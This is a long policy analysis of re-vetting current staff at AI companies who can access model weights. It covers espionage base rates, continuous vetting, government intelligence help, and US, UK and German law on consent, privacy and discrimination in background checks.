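| New vetting | 139 |
| Action by a supervisor | 128 |
| No further action | 97 |

About one person in 670 needed a referral, and about one in 34,000 faced a criminal investigation. At that referral rate, a company of 2,000 would refer three people. The check was fairly quick. Forces had their data ready by the end of February 2023 and had identified all the cases for further investigation by September, although the database could process only part of the data at a time.

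Nearly four in five referrals led to some action, a far better rate than in the polygraph example. One reason is that misconduct of some kind is much more common than espionage. Another is that the 461 cases were those left after forces had sorted the matches and dealt with some people themselves. Forces also found staff who had been victims of or witnesses to crimes and had never received specialist support, an unexpected benefit of vetting.

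The yield was low partly because forces already knew a lot about their staff. The government told the UK Parliament that the purpose was to find intelligence that forces didn't already have. An AI company knows less about its staff, so a first check might find more per person. But it can't search police intelligence, which set this exercise apart from an ordinary criminal-record check. The police were also looking for people who might endanger the public, so a foreign agent with no criminal history would have passed.

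The chair of the Police Federation of England and Wales, which represents rank-and-file officers, called for the check to be repeated every year. Ministers promised £500,000 towards automated, continuous vetting, or less than £2 for each person checked.

### One check or many?

Of Herbig's 209 offenders, 186 committed what she calls classic espionage, which mainly means giving national security secrets to a foreign government. When they began, 134 of them (72 per cent) held a security clearance, so the government had already investigated them and decided to trust them.

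This figure shows that passing a government investigation more thorough than most AI companies could manage doesn't guarantee loyalty. It doesn't show that vetting is useless. Almost everyone who handles classified material has a clearance, so most of the people in a position to betray it have passed a check. Nobody knows how many spies the process has rejected or discouraged from applying.

Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that very few people seek access to secrets with the intention of spying, and they recommended devoting more of the vetting effort to reassessing people who already have access. But they found that at least six Americans had passed a screening and kept their clearances while spying. Vetting isn't designed to uncover spying that is already under way, and a repeat check that asks the same questions may not reveal anything new.

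The exceptions include some very damaging spies. A Cuban intelligence officer recruited Kendall Myers and told him to look for a job in Washington that would give him access to secrets. Cuban intelligence recruited Velazquez while she was a graduate student, years before she held a series of government jobs. People who were already spies when they joined may show no change afterwards. Only the first check, or a later one that covered the years before they were hired, could have caught them.

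If an employee becomes a spy at a random time and each later check has an even chance of catching them, detection takes one and a half check intervals on average. The first check comes after half an interval on average, and missed checks add an average of one more. If the company checks every 13 months, as the SL5 draft requires for weight custodians, the average spy works for about 20 months before detection. If it checks every five years, the average is seven and a half years. Actual delays would be longer, because a check that misses someone once is likely to miss them again for the same reason.

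More checks also mean more false alarms. If each round wrongly flags 5 per cent of loyal staff and the errors are independent, five rounds would flag 23 per cent of them at least once, or about 450 people in a company of 2,000.

Continuous vetting avoids some of this repetition because it reacts only to new events, such as an arrest or a bankruptcy. The company can learn of one within days, even if the next full check is a year away. This helps only if the event leaves a record. Heuer argues in *The Insider Espionage Threat* that a spy needs an opportunity, a motive and the ability to overcome their inhibitions, and that a stressful event then usually triggers the betrayal. A divorce or a debt judgment may appear in public records, but being passed over for promotion won't. A manager is much more likely to notice a missed promotion, and could also do something about it.

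Most people who go through the events that trigger continuous vetting alerts never betray anyone, so these alerts have the same base-rate problem as any other flag. Herbig and Wiskoff's case for continuing assessment rests on when people turned, which is good evidence that one check isn't enough but weaker evidence that automated monitoring would have caught them. For an AI company, the best use of alerts may be to prompt a conversation, with an offer of help where that makes sense.

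Vetting only the people with access also misses outsiders who work with them. Among offenders who began after 1989, 43 per cent held no clearance, up from 18 per cent of those who began before 1980. Across all periods, offenders without a clearance most often worked with an accomplice who had access. At an AI company, the outsider could be an employee's partner or a former colleague, whom the company would not normally vet.

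### What governments can see

According to Heuer, about three-quarters of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage over a 20-year period had volunteered or joined a close friend who had. A volunteer has to contact a foreign government, which gives counterintelligence officers a chance to notice. Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a transcription company in Washington, took home classified papers he was supposed to destroy and offered them to the Soviet Military Office. The FBI noticed him arriving at the office, which his employer had no way of watching.

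A private company has only public records, its own logs and whatever people tell it, while a government may also have police intelligence, intercepted messages, informants and confessions from other spies. The FBI learned about Velazquez only when it questioned Montes after her arrest. The bureau also spent seven years investigating John Yai, a Los Angeles businessman working for North Korea, using wiretaps and secret searches. Yai had been trying to place young Koreans in government jobs with access to classified information, and an ordinary background check on one of them would probably have found nothing wrong.

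Intelligence of this kind can be valuable even if it exists for very few people, because it should produce fewer false alarms. Suppose a government search identifies only one agent in five but wrongly flags just one loyal employee in 2,000. Across five companies like the one in the earlier example, with ten agents among 10,000 staff in total, it would catch two agents and wrongly flag about five people. The check that catches half of agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of loyal employees would catch five agents and wrongly flag about 500 people. These rates are invented, but they show why a company might want government help even if most searches found nothing.

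The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) offers companies help with vetting in general terms. Section 4(c) gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency until 3 October 2026 to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" "assisting with personnel vetting", as well as sharing threat intelligence, joint security research and exercises that test AI systems by attacking them.

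Vetting help is optional under the memorandum, so agencies could form a partnership without providing any. The memorandum doesn't mention staff already in post. Nor does it define vetting, so the help could range from advice on designing a questionnaire to a search of intelligence files. Only the search would give a company information it can't get for itself. The memorandum also creates no enforceable rights, so a company that asks for help and doesn't get it can't sue the government.

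Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect sources and avoid some disclosure problems under California law. But the company would have to restrict a researcher's access without knowing why, and couldn't judge whether the finding was well supported or was about someone else with the same name. The researcher couldn't correct any mistake.

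Sharing threat intelligence may be a better place to start. If an agency tells companies which front firms and recruitment programmes are targeting AI researchers, a company can ask all its staff whether they have heard from them. This doesn't require the government to open a file on anyone, and it also warns employees whom nobody has approached yet.

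## Consent, privacy and employment law for checks on current staff

A company that vets its staff without government help will usually pay a screening firm to do much of the work. In the United States, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act then applies. Despite its name, it covers most reports on individuals that outside firms sell to employers. For the many AI companies based in California, the state's stricter Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) also applies. Both laws protect current staff as well as applicants. According to FindLaw, ICRAA covers any report that an employer uses to decide on someone's promotion, reassignment or retention.

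### From notice to decision in California

Suppose an engineer has worked for four years at an AI company in San Francisco and can access its model weights. The company hires a firm to look into her criminal record, her business interests and her reputation among former colleagues.

The company must tell the employee before it orders the report. The main rule of California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), which FindLaw reproduces, requires a document containing only the disclosure. It must explain the report's purpose and warn her that the report may cover her character, reputation and way of life. It must also name the firm conducting the investigation, describe the investigation's nature and scope, and summarise her right to see the firm's file on her. The company can't proceed until she authorises the report in writing. Federal law also requires written authorisation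 and a disclosure in its own document, but that disclosure can be much shorter.

An employer can be sued over how it notifies current staff of checks and gets their consent. Eileen Connor drove a school bus for a company that First Student acquired in October 2007. First Student had an outside firm check its staff in 2007, 2009 and 2010. It put the 2010 notice in a "Safety Packet" booklet, and a driver who ticked the box to ask for a copy of the report also released the company from all claims arising from the check. According to the California Supreme Court's *Connor v. First Student, Inc* (2018), Connor sued because she thought the notice inadequate and because the company had never obtained her written authorisation. About 1,200 people brought identical claims, and some of them had lost their jobs after the checks. First Student argued that California's Investigative Consumer Reporting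 Agencies Act (ICRAA) was too vague to enforce because it overlaps with a state law on credit reports. The court disagreed and held that an employer must follow both laws where both apply. It didn't decide whether First Student had broken ICRAA.

An employee can sue for the greater of actual damages or $10,000 per violation, plus punitive damages and legal fees, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023). There is little case law on whether the $10,000 applies to each report or to each breach within it. Even at one violation per person, a company that sent the same defective form to 3,000 staff could owe $30 million.

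Federal Trade Commission staff have interpreted the federal law as allowing one authorisation to cover checks throughout a person's employment. According to a 2019 state bill published by LegiPlex, California's rules on disclosure and authorisation differ somewhat from the federal ones. ICRAA applies whenever an employer seeks a report "at any time", and the disclosure has to describe the investigation in question, so a cautious employer in California would use a new form for each round of checks. For the 150 weight custodians in the earlier example, that is only about 12 forms a month. Continuous vetting is harder, because each alert from an outside firm, such as one about an employee's lawsuit, may count as a new report.

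California also limits what the report can contain. A screening firm generally can't report a conviction more than seven years old. Employers may not seek or use records of arrests that didn't lead to a conviction, unless the case is still pending. Employers can't use credit reports for most jobs. An exception for jobs with access to trade secrets would cover the engineer but not everyone in the lowest access tier. The employer has to tell her which exception it is relying on, as Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) notes.

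If an employee ticked the box asking for a copy of her background check report, the company must send it to her within three business days of receiving it, even if the check found nothing.

Suppose instead it found that she is a director of a company in Singapore that she never declared, and her employer wants to withdraw her access to the weights. Federal law requires the employer to give her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights before taking any "adverse action" based on it. In practice, employers then wait several days for her reply. For current staff, adverse action includes any employment decision that adversely affects them, so withdrawing her access could well count even if her pay stays the same. The employer must also send her a notice of the action itself. According to the California Chamber of Commerce's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*, the notice must identify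 the firm, state that the firm didn't make the decision, and tell her that she can dispute the report and get another free copy within 60 days.

The director may be someone else with the same name, in which case the wait protects her. But if the report is right, she could keep her access for several days after learning what her employer knows. A company can reduce this risk by restricting everyone's access while their checks are pending. Those restrictions would apply whatever the reports showed, so they wouldn't be a response to her report.

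Most of these rules do not apply if the employer already suspects the employee of wrongdoing or misconduct. In that case, California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) does not require the employer to notify her, get her authorisation or give her a copy of the report. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act has a similar exemption, but the employer must give her a summary of the findings after acting on them.

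These requirements also seem not to apply if the company uses its own investigators, because ICRAA defines an agency as someone who collects information for a fee to supply reports to third parties. An in-house investigator who finds a public record about a researcher, such as a conviction, a lawsuit or a tax lien, still has to give her a copy within seven days, under the rule in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.53*. She can waive this right, but the company must still give her a copy if it acts against her because of the record. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are already hiring investigators, could therefore do much of their vetting outside ICRAA, but a start-up with no security team would find that much harder.

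### If the employee refuses

The company can't order the report without her signature. But it can move her to work that doesn't need vetting, and can usually dismiss her. Most private-sector staff in California work "at will", so either side can end the job at any time without giving a reason. Neither the federal law nor ICRAA forbids an employer from making authorisation a condition of keeping the job.

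A researcher's contract might allow the company to dismiss her only for good cause. The company can't use a check as a pretext for discrimination, or to punish her for reporting a safety problem to the authorities. It also can't punish her for refusing something it had no right to demand. For example, California employers generally may not ask staff for their social media passwords or make them open personal accounts in front of a manager, so she could decline that part of a check and agree to the rest.

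An employee who would forfeit unvested shares by refusing a check isn't consenting entirely freely, though American law treats her signature on the consent form as valid. The form may be more useful as a way for her to learn that a check is happening, who is doing it and how to correct the result.

### Medical questions, old convictions and polygraphs

The Americans with Disabilities Act protects current staff from health questions more than it protects new hires. After offering someone a job, but before they start, a company can ask about their health as long as it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. Once they have started, it can ask only if the question is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The company normally needs an objective reason to think that a medical condition is affecting the person's work or making them dangerous. California narrows the difference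 by requiring a business justification for questions to new hires as well.

This is a problem for the "Private SF-86" that Thiergart and colleagues want everyone in an AI company to complete. The government form they modelled it on asks about mental health. A company that copied the whole form and gave it to 3,000 existing staff would be asking all of them questions that it could lawfully ask very few of them. It could keep a question about current illegal drug use, which the Act doesn't protect. A question about past treatment for addiction is riskier, because the answer might reveal a disability.

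California extends some of its criminal-record protections for job applicants to current staff. The state's Fair Chance Act bars most employers from asking about convictions until they have made a conditional job offer, and regulates what they do with the answer. Its regulations count a current employee as an applicant if the employer reviews their criminal history because of a change in ownership, management, policy or practice. A new vetting programme is a change of policy, so the Act should apply to most retroactive criminal-record checks.

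The company can't dismiss everyone who turns out to have a conviction. It has to consider how serious each offence was, how long ago it happened and what the person's job involves. If it still wants to act, it must send a preliminary notice with a copy of the background report and allow at least five business days for a reply. It could probably justify removing someone from custody of the model weights over a recent fraud conviction, but removal over a six-year-old drink-driving conviction would be much harder to justify.

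Polygraphs are the most restricted check. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting that applicants or staff take a lie-detector test. An exception allows employers to test current staff when investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The person must have had access to the property, and the employer must have a reasonable suspicion that they were involved and explain its grounds in writing beforehand. The employer can't dismiss someone for failing or refusing the test without other evidence.

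The exception doesn't allow routine screening. The federal government can give polygraph tests to the staff of some defence and intelligence contractors, so a researcher who moved to classified work might have to take one. The examiner would work for a federal agency, though.

### The scientists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The leading US case on retroactive vetting, the Supreme Court's *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), involved people rather like AI researchers. They were 28 employees of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which develops and runs most of America's unmanned space missions. NASA owns JPL, but the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) operates it under contract and employs the staff. Many of these employees had worked there for decades. The government had never investigated any of them, because it routinely checked only civil servants when the 28 were hired.

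That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2004 the president ordered common identification standards for federal employees and contractors' staff. The Commerce Department carried out the order by requiring background checks for contractors' staff with long-term access to federal sites. NASA added the requirement to Caltech's contract in January 2007. JPL's managers told staff that anyone who hadn't completed the process by October would lose access to the laboratory and face dismissal by Caltech. About two months before the deadline, the 28 sued.

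The check was light by national security standards. Staff gave mostly biographical details on Standard Form 85, the government's questionnaire for non-sensitive jobs. The last question was whether they had used, possessed, supplied or made illegal drugs in the past year, and anyone who answered yes had to describe any treatment or counselling. The government then searched federal databases, including the FBI's, and sent forms to former employers, schools, landlords and references. Landlords and references received Form 42, which takes about five minutes to complete. They were asked whether they had any reason to question the person's honesty, and whether they knew anything adverse about matters such as the person's finances, mental or emotional stability, or general behaviour.

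The scientists accepted most of this, but said the open-ended questions on Form 42 and the requirement to disclose drug treatment violated a constitutional right to keep personal information private. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that filed a brief in the case, stresses in its summary, *NASA v. Nelson*, that these were "low-risk" jobs. A federal appeals court agreed that both parts were probably unconstitutional and blocked them while the case continued.

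The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8-0, with Justice Kagan taking no part, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson*. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some right to informational privacy, but held that the government could still ask reasonable questions of this sort, provided that the Privacy Act of 1974 protected the answers from public disclosure.

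The U.S. Supreme Court gave the government much more freedom as an employer than it would have as a regulator of the public. It therefore rejected the argument that the government had to show that each question was necessary or that no less intrusive one would do. It accepted that the government asked about drug treatment so that it could be more lenient with people who had sought help. It also thought open-ended questions made sense, because nobody could list every reason a person might be unsuitable for a job. It made little difference that the scientists worked for contractors, because they did the same kind of work as civil servants. One was the lead troubleshooter for a $568 million space observatory. The fact that they had worked for years without a check didn't help their case either.

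The Court found the questions reasonable partly because such checks are common, and it cited a figure that more than 88 per cent of US companies carry them out. ProPublica's *Supreme Court Errors Are Not Hard to Find* traced the figure to a brief from a trade association of background screeners and concluded that it was baseless. The ruling probably doesn't depend on the figure, because the Court also relied on the government's own long history of checking staff and on the 1.8 million copies of Form 42 that the government sends out each year.

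The decision gives an AI company only limited reassurance. The federal Constitution restrains governments, so it didn't bar private employers from asking these questions in the first place. The main constraints on private employers are statutes such as ICRAA and the disabilities law, which the Court wasn't considering. California's constitution also contains a right to privacy, which the state's courts enforce against private employers by weighing the seriousness of the intrusion against the employer's reasons for it.

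The safeguards also differ, because the U.S. Supreme Court relied heavily on the Privacy Act, which doesn't apply to a private company's vetting files. The Act limits what federal agencies can keep and disclose, and makes some deliberate breaches a crime. The Court was also considering the government's least intrusive questionnaire, which is far shorter than the SF-86.

In NASA v. Nelson (2011), the Supreme Court gave the government wide latitude mainly because it was checking people at its own laboratory, JPL, on projects that it paid for. That reason would not apply if federal agencies vetted researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic under the partnerships that the White House offered in June 2026, because the government would neither own the company nor employ the researchers. This might not matter if the researchers agreed to the check voluntarily. If they would lose their jobs by refusing,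 a court might have to decide the question that the justices left open in 2011, which is whether the Constitution protects a right to informational privacy.

### Would notice warn a spy?

In his Senate testimony, *Stealth Stealing*, Lyons (2026) argued that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking staff for foreign influence. He reasoned that a company shouldn't have to share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. He asked Congress to override the law and give technology companies federal authority to run such checks.

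He has a point. Suppose a screening firm reports that an engineer's former classmate runs a front company for a foreign intelligence service. Her employer might prefer to say nothing and watch what she does. But if she had ticked the box to request a copy, ICRAA would require that she receive the report within three business days. If she were an agent, her handlers would then learn that someone had identified the front company.

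The problem is smaller than Lyons suggests. The screening firm can generally keep its private sources secret unless the employee sues, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.10*. The employer's own investigators can make the same inquiries without producing a report that ICRAA covers. If the employer suspects misconduct, it can also order an outside report without telling the employee.

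That exemption may be wider than it looks, because it covers misconduct as well as crime. Lyons complains that working for a foreign talent programme usually isn't a crime unless someone can prove the theft of a particular trade secret. But if a company has a clear written rule that staff must declare second jobs and foreign funding, hiding a second salary breaks that rule, and an employer with grounds for suspicion can investigate without notice. Having relatives in China wouldn't be enough on its own. A company also couldn't plausibly claim to suspect all 3,000 of its staff, so a routine vetting programme would still need notice and consent.

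He also proposes that the government designate organisations that engage in economic espionage and make it a crime to knowingly accept money from them. Suspecting an employee of taking such money would then count as suspecting wrongdoing, which would have a similar effect without a change to ICRAA.

Overriding ICRAA also wouldn't achieve everything Lyons wants. The Fair Credit Reporting Act would still require notice and written authorisation, as well as a copy of the report before any adverse action. It has an exception for national security investigations, but only federal agencies can use it. The main change would be that people whose employers took no action against them would lose their right to a copy. That would help an employer who wanted to watch a suspected agent quietly, but it would also affect many more loyal employees whose reports contain mistakes.

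Those mistakes are the best reason for keeping the law. The legislature wanted screening firms to act with fairness, impartiality and respect for privacy, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786*. In Connor's case the California Supreme Court said that written authorisation makes people aware of their right to a copy of the report, so that they can correct or dispute it. This is especially useful when false alarms are common. In the earlier example of a company with 2,000 staff, a fairly good check wrongly flagged about 100 loyal people for each agent it caught. Some of them could clear up the problem in minutes if they knew about it. Federal law would entitle them to a copy before their employer acted on the report, but an employer who passes someone over for a sensitive project may never tell them why.

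Just Security proposes a narrower override than Lyons does. Congress would set aside only the relevant procedural rules, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. This is better than Lyons's proposal, but it would still remove protections from the people whose careers depend most on a correct vetting result.

A smaller change would be to delay the employee's copy. California already lets an employer who finds public records during a misconduct investigation withhold them from the employee until the investigation ends. Legislators could allow a similar delay, up to a fixed limit, for people who can reach model weights. An agent would still know that a check was under way, but they would know that anyway in a programme that covers everyone with a given level of access.

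### Staff in London and Munich

The rules on how a company may monitor staff differ greatly between jurisdictions, which matters because AI companies also employ researchers outside the United States. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London. Thiergart and colleagues leave these differences to their separate framework document.

In Britain a signed consent form is much less useful to the employer. The data protection regulator believes employees can rarely consent freely, because they fear what will happen if they refuse. A company usually has to rely on its own legitimate interests and show that the check is necessary and proportionate. This favours a tiered programme, because a financial check is much easier to justify for 150 weight custodians than for all staff.

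British law also restricts criminal-record checks. For an ordinary research job, an employer can usually obtain only a basic certificate, which leaves out "spent" convictions, those old enough for the law to disregard. More detailed certificates are only for listed kinds of work, such as jobs with children. An employer who gets round these limits by making staff request their own police files and hand them over commits a criminal offence.

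In Britain, an employer who dismisses someone with enough service needs one of five kinds of fair reason, such as misconduct or "some other substantial reason", and must act reasonably in treating it as sufficient. Dismissing a researcher for refusing vetting would probably fall under "some other substantial reason". An employment tribunal would consider whether the contract allowed such checks, whether the company had consulted its staff, and whether it could have given the researcher other work. An employee generally needs two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 is due to reduce that to six months in January 2027. Few staff hired before a vetting programme began would then lack this protection.

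Germany, where Google and Amazon do some of their AI research, gives staff a collective say as well. Employees can elect a works council, and where one exists, the employer needs its consent to introduce a staff questionnaire or any software that can monitor how people behave at work. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A company that emailed a "Private SF-86" to its Munich office without going through this process could expect the council to block the form.

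The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets a private employer process information about criminal convictions only where EU or national law authorises it, and German courts generally let employers ask only about offences relevant to the job. In Germany, all but the smallest firms can dismiss someone with more than six months' service only for reasons based on the person, their conduct or the needs of the business. A dismissal is void if the employer did not consult the works council first.

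An AI company with offices in all three countries therefore can't run the same check on everyone who has the same access. If two researchers can copy the weights, the one in Munich may have had a less thorough check than the one in San Francisco, for reasons unrelated to the risk either poses. The company can accept the difference, or it can keep custody of the weights in places where it can check people as thoroughly as it wants.

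## Discrimination law and the re-screening of staff

Checks that follow every rule on notice and consent are still unlawful if they discriminate. The main federal law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It protects current staff as well as applicants. National origin matters most for an AI company, because questions about foreign ties will flag people who grew up abroad more often, and many AI researchers did.

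### Different checks and different results

The simplest violation is to vet staff differently because of where they come from, for example by checking only Chinese-born employees or setting them a harder test. This is disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating members of a protected group differently. Under Title VII, a company can't defend intentional discrimination by showing a good business reason for it.

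A researcher could sue for discrimination without losing her job. In Muldrow v. City of St. Louis (2024), a commander had moved a police sergeant out of the intelligence division. She kept her rank and pay, but the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory transfer can break the law if it leaves the employee somewhat worse off. A researcher who loses access to the model weights and can't continue her research as a result could probably meet that test.

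Disparate impact is harder to avoid. It occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer can't justify the rule. Employees rely on statistics and don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *Waldon et al v. Cincinnati Public Schools* (2013) explains. In the classic case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high-school diploma and intelligence tests for certain jobs, even for existing staff who wanted to transfer into them. These requirements disqualified black employees at a higher rate and had no real connection with how well people did the work.

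An impact claim has up to three stages, set out in the Eighth Circuit's *Williams v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2018). Employees must first identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with "business necessity". If it succeeds, the employees can still win by pointing to an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that would serve it equally well while doing less harm to the group.

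### When 30 foreign-born staff fail

Suppose a company vets 1,000 current staff with these results.

| | Foreign-born | US-born |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 300 | 700 |
| Failed | 30 | 7 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 1% |
| Pass rate | 90% | 99% |

Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a gap as evidence of disparate impact if one group's pass rate is less than 80 per cent of the other's. Here the ratio is 90 to 99, or 91 per cent, so the company appears to be safe.

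Of the 300 foreign-born staff, 30 (10 per cent) failed the re-screening, compared with 7 (1 per cent) of the other 700. If birthplace made no difference, about 11 of the 37 people who failed would be foreign-born. Statisticians compare the gap between the two failure rates with its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance. With an overall failure rate of 3.7 per cent, the standard error is √(0.037 × 0.963 × (1/300 + 1/700)), or about 1.3 percentage points. The actual gap is 9 points, or about seven standard errors. Courts often treat two or three as enough to rule out chance.

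The four-fifths rule does not detect this because nearly everyone passes. With 99 per cent of US-born staff passing, 63 of the 300 foreign-born staff would have to fail before the ratio dropped below 80 per cent. A federal appeals court dealt with the same problem in Jones v. City of Boston (2014), a case about annual drug tests on the hair of serving police officers. More than 99 per cent of white officers and more than 98 per cent of black officers passed. The court held that the gap was statistically significant and that this was enough for the first stage of a claim, regardless of the four-fifths rule.

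Screening is harder to challenge as discriminatory when the tier is small. Suppose only 100 people need the deepest check, and three of the 30 foreign-born staff and one of the 70 US-born staff fail it. The failure rates are similar to those in the larger example, but at least three of the four failures would fall among the foreign-born by chance about 8 per cent of the time. A court might well find that inconclusive. Reducing the number of people with access to the weights therefore lowers the legal risk as well as the number of checks.

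A real claim would also probably concern one country. National origin means the place a person or their ancestors came from, and the same check may have affected British and Chinese researchers very differently. If most of the 30 were Chinese-born, the failure rate for Chinese-born staff would be much higher than 10 per cent.

### Three employers that re-screened their staff

In the summer of 2008 BMW changed the logistics contractor at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Existing workers had to reapply for their jobs, and BMW required the new contractor to check their criminal records. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, later sued. According to the EEOC's *BMW to Pay $1.6 Million and Offer Jobs* (2015), BMW's guidelines excluded everyone with a conviction in certain categories, no matter how old or minor. The previous contractor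 had looked back only seven years, as Employer Law Report's *The use of criminal background checks to make employment decisions* (2015) notes. About 100 people failed the new check, including some who had worked at the factory for years.

The EEOC alleged that 80 per cent of those who failed were black, and sought relief for 56 of them. A court would have needed to know the black share of the whole workforce to interpret that figure. The judge refused both sides' requests to rule in their favour without a trial, according to *EEOC settles background check litigation*, an account by the law firm Littler. BMW settled in September 2015, agreeing to pay $1.6 million and to offer jobs to the 56 and to up to 90 black applicants whom the contractor had turned away. It had already changed its guidelines, and no court decided whether the old ones were unlawful.

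Ohio passed a law in 2007 that required criminal-record checks on all current school employees, even those who didn't look after children. Schools had to dismiss anyone convicted of a listed offence, no matter how long ago. Cincinnati Public Schools removed ten people, nine of them black. One was Gregory Waldon, who had been convicted of felonious assault in 1977. The district had supported his release on parole, rehired him in 1980 and employed him for nearly thirty years. Another was Eartha Britton, an instructional assistant for 18 years, who had been convicted in 1983 of acting as a go-between in a $5 marijuana sale.

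Waldon and Britton sued. The district replied that it had only obeyed state law, but in 2013 a judge refused to dismiss the case. He held that Title VII overrides state law and that the district could have questioned the rule when it saw that nine of the ten were black. He called the policy a "close call". He thought it was justified for serious recent crimes, but that these two employees posed no obvious risk.

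Two years later, however, a different judge ruled for the district in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *Waldon et al v. Cincinnati Public Schools* (2015). He said that because the rule applied across Ohio, the employees had to show a disparity across Ohio, and they had figures only for Cincinnati. He did not rule on business necessity. Looking beyond the city made some sense because, according to Frantz Ward's *Court Says School District Can Be Forced To Hire Felons*, Cincinnati had been more willing than many districts to hire minority applicants with criminal records. A district that had hired fewer such applicants would have had fewer people to dismiss.

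The third employer, Wells Fargo, was following a federal law that bars people convicted of crimes of dishonesty from working for an insured bank without a waiver, however old the conviction. A bank that breaks this law risks fines of up to $1 million a day. In 2012 Wells Fargo re-screened its entire home mortgage division. It asked staff to authorise a new check and to state again whether they had such a conviction, then dismissed those whose records confirmed one. Between December 2011 and March 2013 it dismissed at least 136 black, 56 Latino and 28 white employees because of such convictions.

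Ten black and Latino employees brought a claim, arguing that the bank should have warned staff that they might need a waiver, given them time to apply and sponsored their applications. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the bank in 2018. It held that complying with the statute was a business necessity, even if the policy had a disparate impact. The court rejected the proposed alternatives for lack of evidence. The employees cited a 99 per cent approval rate for waivers, but that figure left out applications that ended without a formal refusal. With those included, the rate was about 57 per cent. The employees also had no data showing that waivers would have narrowed the racial gap.

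Wells Fargo offered at least one re-screened employee, a man named Eggers, leave to get a waiver. According to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, he refused to apply and lost his job. He then applied, got the waiver and turned down the bank's offer to take him back. His age discrimination claim failed.

| Employer | Source of the rule | People affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | Company policy | About 100 | Settlement of $1.6 million and job offers |
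| Cincinnati Public Schools | State law | 10 | Employer won, for lack of statewide figures |
| Wells Fargo | Federal law | At least 220 | Employer won, on business necessity |

The federal statute gave Wells Fargo an almost complete defence. Under the EEOC's 2012 guidance on criminal records, as summarised in *State of Texas v. EEOC et al*, an employer can defend itself by showing that another federal law required what it did, but Title VII overrides a state law that requires discrimination. Ohio's law didn't justify the dismissals in Cincinnati, but it helped the district by making the disparity harder to prove.

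BMW had only its own policy to rely on, and an AI company that vets its staff voluntarily would be in the same position. Complying with the SL5 draft wouldn't be a defence, because the draft is voluntary. But BMW's one settlement is limited evidence, because its rule was unusually crude and a company with a better one might have gone to trial and won. All three cases were also about old convictions and race, whereas the most likely claim against an AI company would be about foreign ties and national origin.

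### Could an AI company justify its checks?

The company would have a good case for checking people who can copy the model weights. It could point to the theft of Google's chip designs and to the damage a single copy could do. The case for giving catering staff the same check is much weaker, so access tiers help the company show business necessity as well as reduce costs.

Justifying what counts as a failure is harder. If the company automatically fails anyone with relatives in China, it has to explain why that rule identifies people who are a risk. The PERSEREC studies can't show this because they covered only spies. The Ohio judge who heard the Cincinnati case in 2013 relied on an older ruling that a sweeping ban can violate Title VII if it has a disproportionate racial impact and rests on a "tenuous or insubstantial basis". A rule about undeclared payments from a foreign government would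 be far easier to defend.

He also gave weight to the two employees' decades of good work. This makes sense for an old assault or a $5 drug sale, because each further year without trouble makes a repeat less likely. A good work record is less persuasive when the concern is espionage, because a spy has a strong reason to be a good employee.

Staff could also argue that the company had a less harmful alternative. An obvious candidate is Just Security's proposal to judge each person by "contacts and conduct" rather than nationality. Another is to treat a flag only as a reason to investigate further. In the earlier example, suppose investigators interview all 37 people who failed and clear 27 of the 30 foreign-born staff and four of the seven US-born. Three people in each group still fail, which is 1 per cent of all foreign-born staff and 0.4 per cent of all US-born staff. That gap is only about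 one standard error, so an impact claim based on the final decisions would probably not succeed.

The appeals court relied on a similar idea when the Boston police case returned to it in 2016. It accepted that the city had good reason to test its officers for drugs, but sent the case back because a jury might find that follow-up urine tests for those who failed the hair test would have been as accurate and less harmful to black officers. The same reasoning would favour follow-up interviews, but the company would have to avoid punishing people while they waited. If all 37 lost their access for six months, the original gap would reappear in the suspensions.

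Better access control is the alternative to re-screening that a company would find hardest to argue against. If two people must approve every operation on the weights and the hardware prevents copying, employees could ask why the company also needs to know about their relatives. The company could answer that two insiders might collude, or that some research can't be done under those controls. That answer is reasonable for staff who have custody of the weights, but it may not be for those who can only send queries to a model.

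A company can't remove a disparity by applying a looser standard to foreign-born staff, because that would be disparate treatment of everyone else. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black ones. The Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that using them would have made it liable. It is safer to fix the test before anyone takes it, for example by trying the criteria on a small group and dropping those that flag many people but uncover no real problems.

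### The national security exception

Section 703(g) of Title VII makes an exception for jobs subject to a national security requirement. An employer may refuse to hire or may dismiss someone who hasn't met the requirement or no longer meets it, so the exception applies to existing staff. But the requirement has to come from a security programme under a federal statute or an executive order of the president, so an employer's own judgement about national security isn't enough.

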